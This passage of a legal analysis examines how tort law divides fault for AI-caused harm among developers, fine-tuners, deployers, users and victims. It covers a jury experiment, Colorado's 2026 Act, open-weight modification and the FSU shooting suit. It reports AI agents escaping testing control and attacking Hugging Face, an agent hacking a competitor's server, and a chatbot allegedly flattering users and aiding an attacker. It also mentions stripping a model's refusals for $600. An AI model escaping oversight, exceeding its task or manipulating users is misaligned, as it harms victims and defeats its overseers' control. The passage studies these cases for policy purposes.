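Jurors may also want to blame the AI system itself, which cannot appear on a verdict form. Nguyen and colleagues studied where that blame goes in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they recorded their questions and planned analysis before collecting the data. They recruited 199 participants online in the United States, and each judged two of four invented cases with a $100,000 loss. Besides the diet plan, the cases involved a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping, a novel that leaked after an editor uploaded it to a chatbot, and an AI agent that deleted a shop's records from a shared server.

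The participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. After the researchers told them that the AI could not bear fault, the participants divided it again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks on both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants did so more often where the system had clearly contributed to the harm. They gave the AI a share in 40 per cent of answers about the novel and 37 per cent of those about the deleted records, compared with 16 per cent for the kidnapping and 10 per cent for the diet.

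Nguyen and colleagues compare the second answer with two benchmarks to trace where the AI's share went. Under the absolute measure, the deployer should take on the AI's entire share and the other shares should stay the same. Under the proportional measure, the three remaining shares should grow by the same factor until they total 100 per cent. Three participants gave the same first answer about the leaked novel, and one of them then changed it as follows.

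| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Absolute benchmark | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Proportional benchmark | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This participant gave the deployer 25 points less than the absolute benchmark and 17 less than the proportional one. The deployer's share was even lower than when the AI could also be assigned a share of the blame. Another of the three answered 12, 47 and 41 per cent, which shifts 8 points to the victim and user on the absolute measure and none on the proportional one.

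Participants had blamed the AI in 97 usable answers. On the absolute measure, blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of these (73 per cent). On the proportional measure, which Nguyen and colleagues could calculate for 95 answers, blame moved this way in 26 (27 per cent).

The higher figure assumes that a deployer should answer for everything its system does, which is how American law treats employers. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to extending this rule to AI. If the rule does not apply, it is reasonable for a juror simply to scale up the other shares, so the 27 per cent figure is better evidence that blame shifts towards victims and users in particular.

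Even that figure is a little uncertain, because some people may simply have changed their minds, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list.

The shift can greatly reduce what a victim collects. Under several liability, if the user has no assets, the victim in the table collects $30,000, compared with $55,000 if the deployer had to pay the AI's share. The deployer saves the difference without making its system any safer.

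The study does not test how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer, which is what a foundation model developer would most want to know. In every case a single company had both developed and deployed the system, and there was no fine-tuner. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a separate developer and deployer would settle their shares by contract, which is plausible if both are solvent. If one cannot pay, however, a victim under several liability depends on the jury's split, and nobody knows whether blame taken from an AI would go to the firm that trained it or the firm whose name is on the product. The kidnapping case also left the anonymous scammer off the form, although a real defendant would probably have tried to add him.

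In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how their percentages would translate into payments, then answered again with a live calculator. Some learned only rules under which payments vary smoothly with fault, while others learned a rule with a threshold, such as the 50 per cent bar on victims. Few people adjusted their findings to get past a threshold. In the group that learned a threshold rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed one, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues pooled the four threshold rules and estimate that learning of one raised the rate of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

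The few participants who moved a share of fault across the threshold seldom admitted why. One cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to avoid the bar on recovery, but gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 per cent after assuming, with no basis in the case, that the deployer had promised to keep the data safe.

Colorado judges must tell jurors how the victim's share of fault affects the award, but must not tell them the effect of dividing fault among the defendants. The experiment suggests that withholding this information makes little difference. It was a weak test, though, because the participants did not know who could afford to pay, while real jurors can guess that a large AI company has more money than one of its users. The participants also all had university degrees and worked alone, whereas jurors deliberate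 together.

### Verdicts against technology firms

A few real juries have divided fault between a technology company and somebody else.

| Case | Fault shares | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% | Tesla has appealed |
| *K.G.M.* social media trial (2026) | Meta 70%, YouTube 30% | Both firms have appealed |
| Riley family's case against Tesla | Tesla 1%, others 99% | Appeals court sided with Tesla in 2025 |

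*Benavides* is the closest of these to an AI agent case. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when it went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. McGee was no longer a defendant because he had already settled, according to CBT News.

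Tesla's share of the compensation came to $42.6 million, which implies a total loss of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which the percentages of fault did not reduce. Tesla therefore owes almost twice the entire loss, although the jury found it one third responsible. An award like this more than restores the incentive to prevent harm that dividing the loss takes away, but a developer can't be sure that a jury will make one, and it is likely to be challenged on appeal.

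The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby. The Chamber argues that the punitive damages are excessive and that carmakers have no duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) has also filed a brief supporting Tesla.

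Shares of fault can vary widely between cases, and in the Riley case Tesla's was only 1%. An 18-year-old died in a fiery crash after driving a Tesla at 116 miles an hour, and his father sued over the design of the car's battery system. WLRN's *Appeals court says Tesla only 1% responsible in lawsuit* (2025) reports that the same appeals court upheld the lower court's decision. The facts were very different from those in *Benavides*, so the two results do not conflict.

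Whether a developer would take the $30 million precaution, though, depends on where its share falls between 1 and 33 per cent. Under negligence, on the generous view of causation, skipping the precaution costs an expected $2 million at a 1 per cent share and $66 million at 33 per cent. A developer that thought the two shares equally likely would expect to pay $34 million and would narrowly choose to take the precaution. Two car crashes are no basis for such an estimate, but there is little other evidence.

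In the social media case, a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, blamed her depression and anxiety on compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube as a child. The Los Angeles jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). It assigned 70 per cent of the fault to Meta, which owns Instagram, and Good Morning America reports that the remaining 30 per cent went to YouTube. That left no share for TikTok or Snap, which she had also sued but which settled (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The judge denied Meta and YouTube a new trial in June, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta and then YouTube appealed in July.

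Settlements have involved much larger sums, without any jury setting a percentage of fault. Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to end a trial over claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In October it settled with another teenager partway through her trial, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports. In a private suit like hers, the likely shares of fault influence what each side will accept, so verdicts such as *K.G.M.* have some effect beyond the few cases that juries decide.

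None of these juries had to divide fault between a developer and a deployer. Tesla both built the driver-assistance system and sold the car, while Meta and YouTube each harmed the same person through their own platforms. The litigation over Character.AI, a chatbot company, is closer to a developer-deployer case. *Acting with AI* reports that the plaintiffs in *A.F. v. Character Technologies* also brought claims against Google as a provider of the technology. A jury in a case like that would have to compare the fault of the firm that ran the chatbot with the fault of a firm that supplied its technology.

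### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation". This rule, in section 6-1-1707, covers claims under state anti-discrimination law where an automated system materially influenced an important decision about somebody, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a home. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

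Suppose a lender's scoring tool marks down applicants from one ethnic group, and a rejected applicant proves a loss of $100,000. If the developer is 70 per cent at fault and the lender 30 per cent, their shares are $70,000 and $30,000. The Act creates no new joint and several liability, though it preserves any that existing law allows. It also gives the defendants no new way to shift part of the loss to the applicant.

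The Act has no list of factors for judging relative fault, but its other provisions should produce useful evidence. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's known risks and limitations, the kinds of data they trained it on, and how to monitor it. Both must keep records for at least three years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, but in a discrimination case the records could show whether the developer knew about a bias and whether the lender ignored a warning.

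This gives developers a fairly strong reason to disclose flaws and a weaker one to fix them. A warning takes little effort and shifts blame to any deployer that keeps using the tool after receiving it. That is the right result if the deployer is better placed to deal with the problem. If only the developer can retrain the model, the warning may lower the developer's share of fault without fixing the bias, unless deployers respond by buying a different tool.

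The Act's definition of "developer" includes firms that substantially modify a system for use in such decisions, so it will cover some fine-tuners. The Act also voids contract terms that would shift liability for a firm's own discriminatory conduct between developer and deployer. It less clearly covers the company that trained the underlying model, because a developer is not liable under the section for uses that it did not intend, market or contract for. If the model is general-purpose, the case against its developer may end on that ground before anyone compares fault.

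## When someone else's act relieves the developer

Jurors can assign a developer a share of the fault only if it is still in the case when they divide the fault. The developer may be able to get out earlier by arguing that another firm changed the model so much that the result was no longer the developer's product, or that a criminal used the model for something the developer never intended. If the court agrees, the developer pays nothing, even if it could easily have prevented the harm.

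Courts have sensible reasons to sometimes accept the argument that someone else's act relieves the developer of liability. A firm that must pay for all the harm strangers do with its product may have no way to reduce what it pays except by leaving the market. But many precautions serve only to stop strangers from doing harm, and a developer that never pays for that harm has no financial reason to take them.

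### A part in somebody else's product

In American product liability, section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (American Law Institute, 1998) covers firms that supply parts. A component supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and the defect caused the injury. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. A company that sells sound valves to a careless boiler maker is therefore not liable when the boiler explodes, unless its engineers helped to design the boiler.

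*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on this doctrine to recommend that courts in AI cases consider each party's expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context of deployment, whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how far each party took part in the harm. For a foundation model, these factors conflict because the developer usually has the most expertise but knows the least about the context.

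In the boiler case, the model's tendency to override alarms is arguably a defect in the component, because it would be dangerous in almost any industrial product. The missing pressure limit is a fault in the integration. If the developer only sold access to the model, it can be liable for the first but not the second, but if its engineers advised the deployer on connecting the model to the plant, it can be liable for both. The doctrine therefore gives a developer some reason to refuse to advise, even though its engineers might have noticed the missing limit. This effect is probably modest where customers pay well for such help.

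A federal judge in Florida applied the doctrine to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The plaintiff's son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. She alleged that Google had helped integrate its technology into the chatbot, and the judge allowed her claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. The judge also accepted that the chatbot may be a product, a point that George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) highlights. The parties settled before a jury could consider either question.

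### Changes after the sale

Product liability traditionally also requires that the product reach the injured person without substantial change. New York's highest court applied this strictly in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory had bought a plastics moulding machine with a safety gate, then cut a hole in the gate to suit its production. A young employee reached through the hole and the machine injured his hand. The jury put 40 per cent of the fault on the manufacturer, but the court held that it owed nothing, because the buyer had destroyed a key safety feature. It did not matter whether the manufacturer could have foreseen this. (New York courts later made room for claims that the maker had designed the safety device to come off, or had failed to warn of the danger.)

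Few products are as easy to alter as an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to copy and train further. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on computing power to train such a model and teaches it to refuse requests for malicious software. A fine-tuner spends $600 removing the refusals and posts the result online. A criminal uses the altered model to write ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The ransomware takes down a hospital's systems, and a patient suffers injuries that a court values at $5 million.

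Whether the fine-tuner has made a "substantial" modification depends heavily on the test. The European Commission and the EU's Product Liability Directive each have one. Hacker and Holweg propose a third in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, and Colorado adopted a fourth in its 2026 Act on automated decisions.

| Test | What makes a change substantial | Does the $600 change qualify? |
|---|---|---|
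| Commission guideline under the AI Act | More than a third of the original computing power | No |
| Hacker and Holweg | Computing power, together with an assessment of new or greater risk | Yes, if greater risk can be enough by itself |
| Product Liability Directive | A new purpose, type or performance that the manufacturer did not foresee, plus greater danger | Perhaps, depending on what the developer foresaw |
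| Colorado's Act | A material change in the intended or advertised use | Probably not |

The Commission published its guideline in July 2025 to help firms work out who has duties under the AI Act. It does not determine who pays damages. As a rough criterion, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If both firms pay the same price for computing power, the threshold in the example is $20 million, about 33,000 times what the fine-tuner spent. Fine-tuning usually costs so little that almost no fine-tuner will reach the threshold.

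The guideline is simple, and it spares small firms that adapt a model for harmless purposes. But it measures danger poorly here, because removing a safeguard costs so much less than training a model. The developer remains the provider of the original model, but nobody has a provider's duties for the altered one. The threshold is also the same whether the developer's safeguards cost $600 or $6 million to remove, so the developer's own care does not affect the result.

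Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold and add what they call consequence scanning, an assessment of whether the change introduces or amplifies a risk. They borrow an engineering technique, failure mode and effects analysis, which ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Removing a model's refusals would rank high on severity at least. Hacker and Holweg also want one test to serve both the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, so that a firm that becomes the provider of a modified model also becomes its manufacturer and is liable for its defects. Small firms would get simpler compliance rules but no relief from liability.

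To trace a fault, they propose keeping a copy of the original model and testing it alongside the modified one. If the original behaves well under standard conditions, they think it reasonable to attribute the problem to the later firm. This should work well when a fine-tuner accidentally weakens a model's safety training. It is less fair in the ransomware case. The original passes because its refusals are still in place, but the test does not measure how easily they can be removed. A more useful test would have the developer spend $600 trying to remove them before release.

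Hacker and Holweg's proposal, as it stands, protects developers who test and document the original model and warn others about its known limitations. A developer would generally not be liable for risks that arise solely from how someone else applies the model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. This rewards useful work, but it doesn't reward making safeguards hard to remove.

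The Product Liability Directive governs products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes a manufacturer too and is strictly liable. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it increases the danger or creates a new one. It must also alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.

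Oddly, this last condition gives an advantage to developers that never considered how others might alter their model. A developer that wrote "users will probably strip out the refusals" in its risk assessment will find it harder to argue that the fine-tuner's change was substantial, and that the altered model is therefore somebody else's product.

Still, even when someone else becomes the new manufacturer, the original one remains liable for defects that were there when the model left its control. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that a product's defectiveness under the Directive depends partly on how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The patient's lawyer would argue that refusals anyone can remove for $600 were defective from the start. If courts accept that argument, the developer has a reason to build refusals that are harder to remove. The fine-tuner may escape liability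 altogether, since the Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Colorado's Act covers discrimination and would not apply to ransomware, but other laws could easily adopt its approach. The Act defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. If an unaffiliated firm makes such a change, the earlier company no longer counts as a developer. If the $600 fine-tuner advertised the altered model as a general-purpose assistant, as the original developer did, the fine-tuning would not count as a substantial modification. The original developer would probably still escape liability, because it never intended anyone to write ransomware with the model.

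The Act also exempts a company whose component ends up in a decision-making system without the company's "actual knowledge". This standard is more generous than one based on what the company should have known. Under it, developers benefit from writing a narrow statement of intended uses and from not asking what their customers are building.

### What an open-weight developer can still do

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release or see who is using a copy. But before release, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test how well the safeguards survive further training, or decide to keep the weights private.

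Suppose the developer could have spent $2 million to make the refusals much harder to remove, and that this would have prevented four injuries like the patient's, with total losses of $20 million. Under a rule like the one in *Robinson*, the precaution would save the developer nothing, because the fine-tuner's change relieves it of liability in every case. If the developer instead expected to pay 20 per cent of each loss, the precaution would save it $4 million and would be worth taking. Any share above 10 per cent would be enough to justify the precaution, which is an argument for treating modification as one factor in setting the developer's share rather than as a complete defence.

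One good objection is that researchers and small firms get a lot of value from open-weight models while the developer collects little of it, so even partial liability could stop some releases that benefit society. This supports limiting liability when the developer has taken reasonable precautions. Another good objection is that if the criminal could have used another company's model just as easily, this developer's release made no difference to the patient. That is a question about causation that a court would have to answer on the evidence, and it gets harder as more capable open-weight models become available.

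### Crimes by users

A superseding cause is a later act that a court treats as ending an earlier party's liability. A crime is the usual example. In the older cases, courts mostly considered whether the defendant could have foreseen the later act. Under the more recent Restatement on physical harm, the test is whether the injury resulted from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

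A landlord who leaves the lock on an apartment building broken is careless because a burglar might get in. The burglary therefore cannot relieve the landlord of liability, since the lock was meant to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that stops an AI model from helping to plan an attack. It exists because some users are violent, so if leaving it out was careless, a user's violence should not excuse the developer. The parties would then argue over whether leaving it out was careless and whether the model's help made any difference.

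Even if the developer stays in the case, the jury will probably put most of the fault on the attacker, who seldom has any money. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, a party that is liable because it failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. If an attack causes $20 million in losses and the jury puts 90 per cent of the fault on the attacker and 10 per cent on the developer, a developer liable on this basis would owe the full $20 million.

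| Rule | What the developer pays |
|---|---|
| The attack is a superseding cause | Nothing |
| Several liability | $2 million |
| Section 14 | $20 million |

If a safeguard that costs $6 million a year would prevent one such attack a year, the developer will pay for it only if section 14 applies. The rationale is that a duty to guard against a criminal would have very little effect if the defendant could always shift most of the damages to the criminal.

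Section 14 is harsh on a defendant that was only slightly careless. A developer facing the full loss from every attack might also go too far, reading private conversations or reporting users who are only writing crime fiction. The Restatement is not law until a court adopts it, and states differ. Much would depend on what counts as a "specific" risk. Failing to act on a user's stated plan to attack a school fits the rule quite well, but releasing a model that generally answers questions a little too readily does not obviously fit.

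### The Florida State University suit

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded five or six others (accounts differ). PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that prosecutors have charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on the time, place and weapons (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

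Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. In *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she also named Ikner as a defendant, so the parties do not have to argue over the fault of someone outside the case. She alleges that he discussed his plans with ChatGPT over several months, and that the conversations taken together would have alerted any thinking person. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to refuse to continue such conversations and to flag them for human review. She also alleges that OpenAI received internal warnings in 2024 that GPT-4o flattered and manipulated users, and released it anyway.

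OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and was not obliged to warn anyone. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company has also argued, against three suits over the shooting, that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. No ruling on the dismissal requests appears in coverage up to early December 2026. (Florida's attorney general has a separate suit against OpenAI under consumer-protection law. A federal judge sent it back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge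 sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.)

The product argument is the easiest of these for a legislature to settle. The ruling in *Garcia* already goes against OpenAI on this point, though it does not bind other trial judges. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, presents the bill as a way to make companies design their systems safely instead of rushing them to market. The bill would give victims a clearer route into court, but classifying ChatGPT as a product would not settle whether a user's crime relieves OpenAI of liability.

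OpenAI's argument about factual information is partly about causation, because a person can learn how a gun works from its manual and when a student union is busy by standing outside it. Joshi herself alleges that the gunman's shotgun failed to fire and that he then used a handgun, so ChatGPT's alleged advice about the shotgun cannot have caused her husband's death. Her case is stronger where it rests on the other advice or on the missed chance to alert somebody. The missed alert also fits section 14 most closely, because the purpose of an alert would have been to stop an intentional attack. She would still have to show that an alert would have reached the police in time and that they would have acted on it.

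The claim that OpenAI could not have known affects developers' behavior the most. Presumably no employee read the conversations, but the company had them on its servers. If a court considers only what employees knew, a company can best limit its liability by never reading conversations. By contrast, Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegations that staff flagged as dangerous the messages of the person behind a February 2026 school shooting, and that OpenAI's leadership rejected their recommendation to notify the police.

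That allegation, if true, looks much worse for OpenAI than anything in the Florida suit. But a company with no monitoring system has no warnings to ignore, and a court can avoid rewarding it for that by asking what a reasonable system would have found. Ordinary negligence law allows this, since it covers what a defendant should have known as well as what it knew.

Florida law could also make OpenAI's share unusually large. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court refused to let careless businesses shift part of the fault to a gunman who had shot a customer in a shop's car park. In 2023 the legislature reversed this rule for property owners sued over crimes on their premises, but the change does not mention technology companies. If the older decision still applies to them, OpenAI could owe the entire loss even without section 14.

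### Proposals to shield developers

Several proposals would protect developers from such claims by statute. In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed that private bodies authorised and overseen by the government should certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill from the same year, would protect a developer from suits over mistakes by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use its AI, if the developer had published specified information about how its model works and where it fails.

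The case for a shield is stronger than it may seem right after reading about a shooting. A general-purpose model has hundreds of millions of users, but a jury sees one user's conversation after the fact and is likely to find the warning signs obvious. An expert certifier could instead look at the model's overall record and weigh the attacks a safeguard would prevent against the innocent people it would obstruct. A developer would also know in advance what it had to do, which would remove much of the uncertainty about reasonable care.

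A certificate rewards a developer only for meeting the certifier's standard. If the developer finds a danger that the certifier missed, fixing it does not reduce the developer's liability. Certifiers that depend on fees from developers might also compete by lowering their standards. The RISE Act's condition would reward publishing a model's weaknesses, which helps a doctor who reads about them but not the victim of a crime. An unconditional shield would not reward any precaution. Congress came fairly close to such a shield in 2005, when it protected gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products.

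Opponents of liability shields reply that only the developer can build safeguards into the model. This is slightly exaggerated, since a deployer can add filters, and parents, gun sellers and the police can sometimes intervene. But only the developer can control what the model learns in training and most of what it refuses to do. Liability can also do little more to deter the attacker. The man accused of the Florida shooting faces a possible death sentence, and the prospect of owing damages as well would have added little deterrence. Civil liability rules affect OpenAI's future conduct more than that of any other party in the case.

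A legislature could compromise by withdrawing the shield from any developer that knew a safeguard was failing. That would again reward developers for not finding out, unless they also had to test their safeguards regularly to keep the shield.

### Harm that nobody intended

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though no criminal had asked them to. According to the California Attorney General's *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging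 Face.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a statement in which OpenAI did not deny the intrusion. OpenAI said that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

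OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so it has almost nobody else to blame. It could perhaps point to weak security at Hugging Face, which would reduce what Hugging Face recovers in its own suit. It cannot avoid liability in California by arguing that the agents acted autonomously.

Product liability would probably not help Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not sold these models to anyone. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but California says the agents should never have left the research environment. If California is right, Hugging Face's natural claim is negligence. It could also argue that testing agents with such hacking ability is an abnormally dangerous activity. OpenAI could not easily reply that the agents had left its control, because it was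 still running them.

OpenAI's remaining defence would be that nobody could have predicted what the agents did. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that this should fail, relying mainly on cases from Britain and other Commonwealth countries. The defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm, not how it comes about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered burns when one exploded. His claim succeeded because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, the defence would fail if a company knew that its agents behaved unpredictably and could hack.

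The California Attorney General says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Each incident makes later ones easier to foresee, although only those before July are relevant to the July attack. This gives developers more reason not to record near misses. Publishing them also raises the standard for competitors, who can no longer claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

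California's suit partly counters that incentive because the state treats misleading statements about safety as wrongs in themselves. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents. So a developer cannot safely keep quiet while assuring the public that its testing is secure, but it could still avoid trouble by making fewer promises and keeping fewer records.

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Smalley reports that it wants an order to stop the practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalty's deterrent effect depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each of a million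 Californians who had read a misleading assurance, the figure would be $2.5 billion. Neither figure measures the damage to Hugging Face, so a developer would learn more from the penalty about being careful in what it tells the public than about how much to spend on a secure test environment. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might have more effect than the money.

### Reckless design and reckless deployment

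Deciding who should pay is harder when the agent is already on the market and someone other than the developer is using it. Suppose a small retailer asks an agent to find out what its competitors charge, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server and destroys data worth $2 million. Neither the retailer nor the developer intended this.

In September 2026 Hawley announced a bill for cases like this. It would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced the legislation (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

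The bill's division of responsibility is attractive because each party answers for the decisions it controls. The developer decides how readily the agent will break into a computer to finish a task, and the user decides what to connect it to and how closely to watch it. A bad decision by one would not automatically excuse the other. Recklessness is also a reasonable minimum for criminal penalties, since few people would want to imprison an engineer for an ordinary mistake.

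A recklessness standard for damages leaves a large gap. In tort law, recklessness usually means going ahead despite a serious risk that the defendant knew about, or that was obvious from facts it knew. The retailer in the example was at worst careless. The developer may also have been careless, by testing the agent too little to discover that it would hack a server to get a list of prices. If both were merely careless, then under the usual meaning of recklessness the competitor would recover nothing under the bill and would have to rely on state negligence law.

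The standard also favours a developer that tested too little over one that saw its agent break into servers during testing and released it anyway. The second developer should be liable, but the distinction gives companies a reason to test less, because a release that would otherwise be careless can become reckless once tests have revealed the danger. This problem shrinks as incidents like the attack on Hugging Face become widely known, because a developer can then hardly deny that the risk was obvious.

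Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at Hawley's hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the competitor for the break-in whether or not it had tested the agent or knew of the problem. The developer would then have a reason to find the problem before release, but it would also have to pay for some break-ins that no reasonable testing would have revealed.

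Ohm also thinks existing state tort law can handle much of this, because judges have adapted it to new situations for centuries. Congress may leave the matter to the courts. Roll Call reports that most of the other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China. On the day Hawley announced his bill, the White House released safety commitments by AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding".

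## Joint and several liability and the contracts that shift it

When one of the parties at fault cannot pay, the law has to decide who bears that party's share of the damages. This matters a lot to foundation model developers, because they will often be the richest party in the case.

### The $10 million loss under three rules

In the boiler case, the developer was 20 per cent at fault, the fine-tuner 15, the deployer 25 and the user 40. The fine-tuner can pay only $0.5 million and the user nothing. We assume the developer and the deployer could each pay the full $10 million.

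Under several liability, the neighbour collects $2 million from the developer, $2.5 million from the deployer and $0.5 million from the fine-tuner, but does not recover the other $5 million.

Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can demand the whole $10 million from any one of them, and will pick one that has the money. If it picks the developer, the developer pays $10 million, then recovers $2.5 million from the deployer and $0.5 million from the fine-tuner in contribution, for a net loss of $7 million. If it picks the deployer instead, the deployer loses $7.5 million and the developer $2 million. The firm that pays first bears the entire shortfall, which seems an arbitrary way to allocate it.

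Some states avoid this by reallocating uncollectible shares. The court divides the missing $5 million between the solvent defendants in proportion to their fault, 20 to 25. The developer's total is then $2 million plus 20/45 of $5 million, or about $4.22 million.

| Rule | Developer | Fine-tuner | Deployer | User | Neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $0 | $5 million |
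| Joint and several, developer pays first | $7.0 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Joint and several, with reallocation | $4.22 million | $0.5 million | $5.28 million | $0 | $10 million |

Nguyen and colleagues cite two California decisions from 1983 that reallocate in this way. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, the solvent defendants were 10 and 40 per cent at fault, and an insolvent party was 50 per cent at fault. The court refused to split the insolvent party's share equally and made the solvent defendants pay 20 and 80 per cent of the loss. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, the victim, an injured driver who was 20 per cent at fault, also had to absorb some of the shortfall. A solvent defendant was 10 per cent at fault, so the driver bore two thirds of the insolvent defendant's share.

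Contribution is less dependable than the table suggests. The developer may have to bring a separate claim, and in California it has one year from payment to do so, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart updated in June 2026. A settlement can also block the claim. Suppose the deployer settles with the neighbour for $1 million before trial and a California court finds the settlement was in good faith. The developer then owes the other $9 million and can recover only the fine-tuner's $0.5 million. Courts are supposed to reject settlements that are far too low, but they have to judge this before the jury assigns percentages.

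### What American states do

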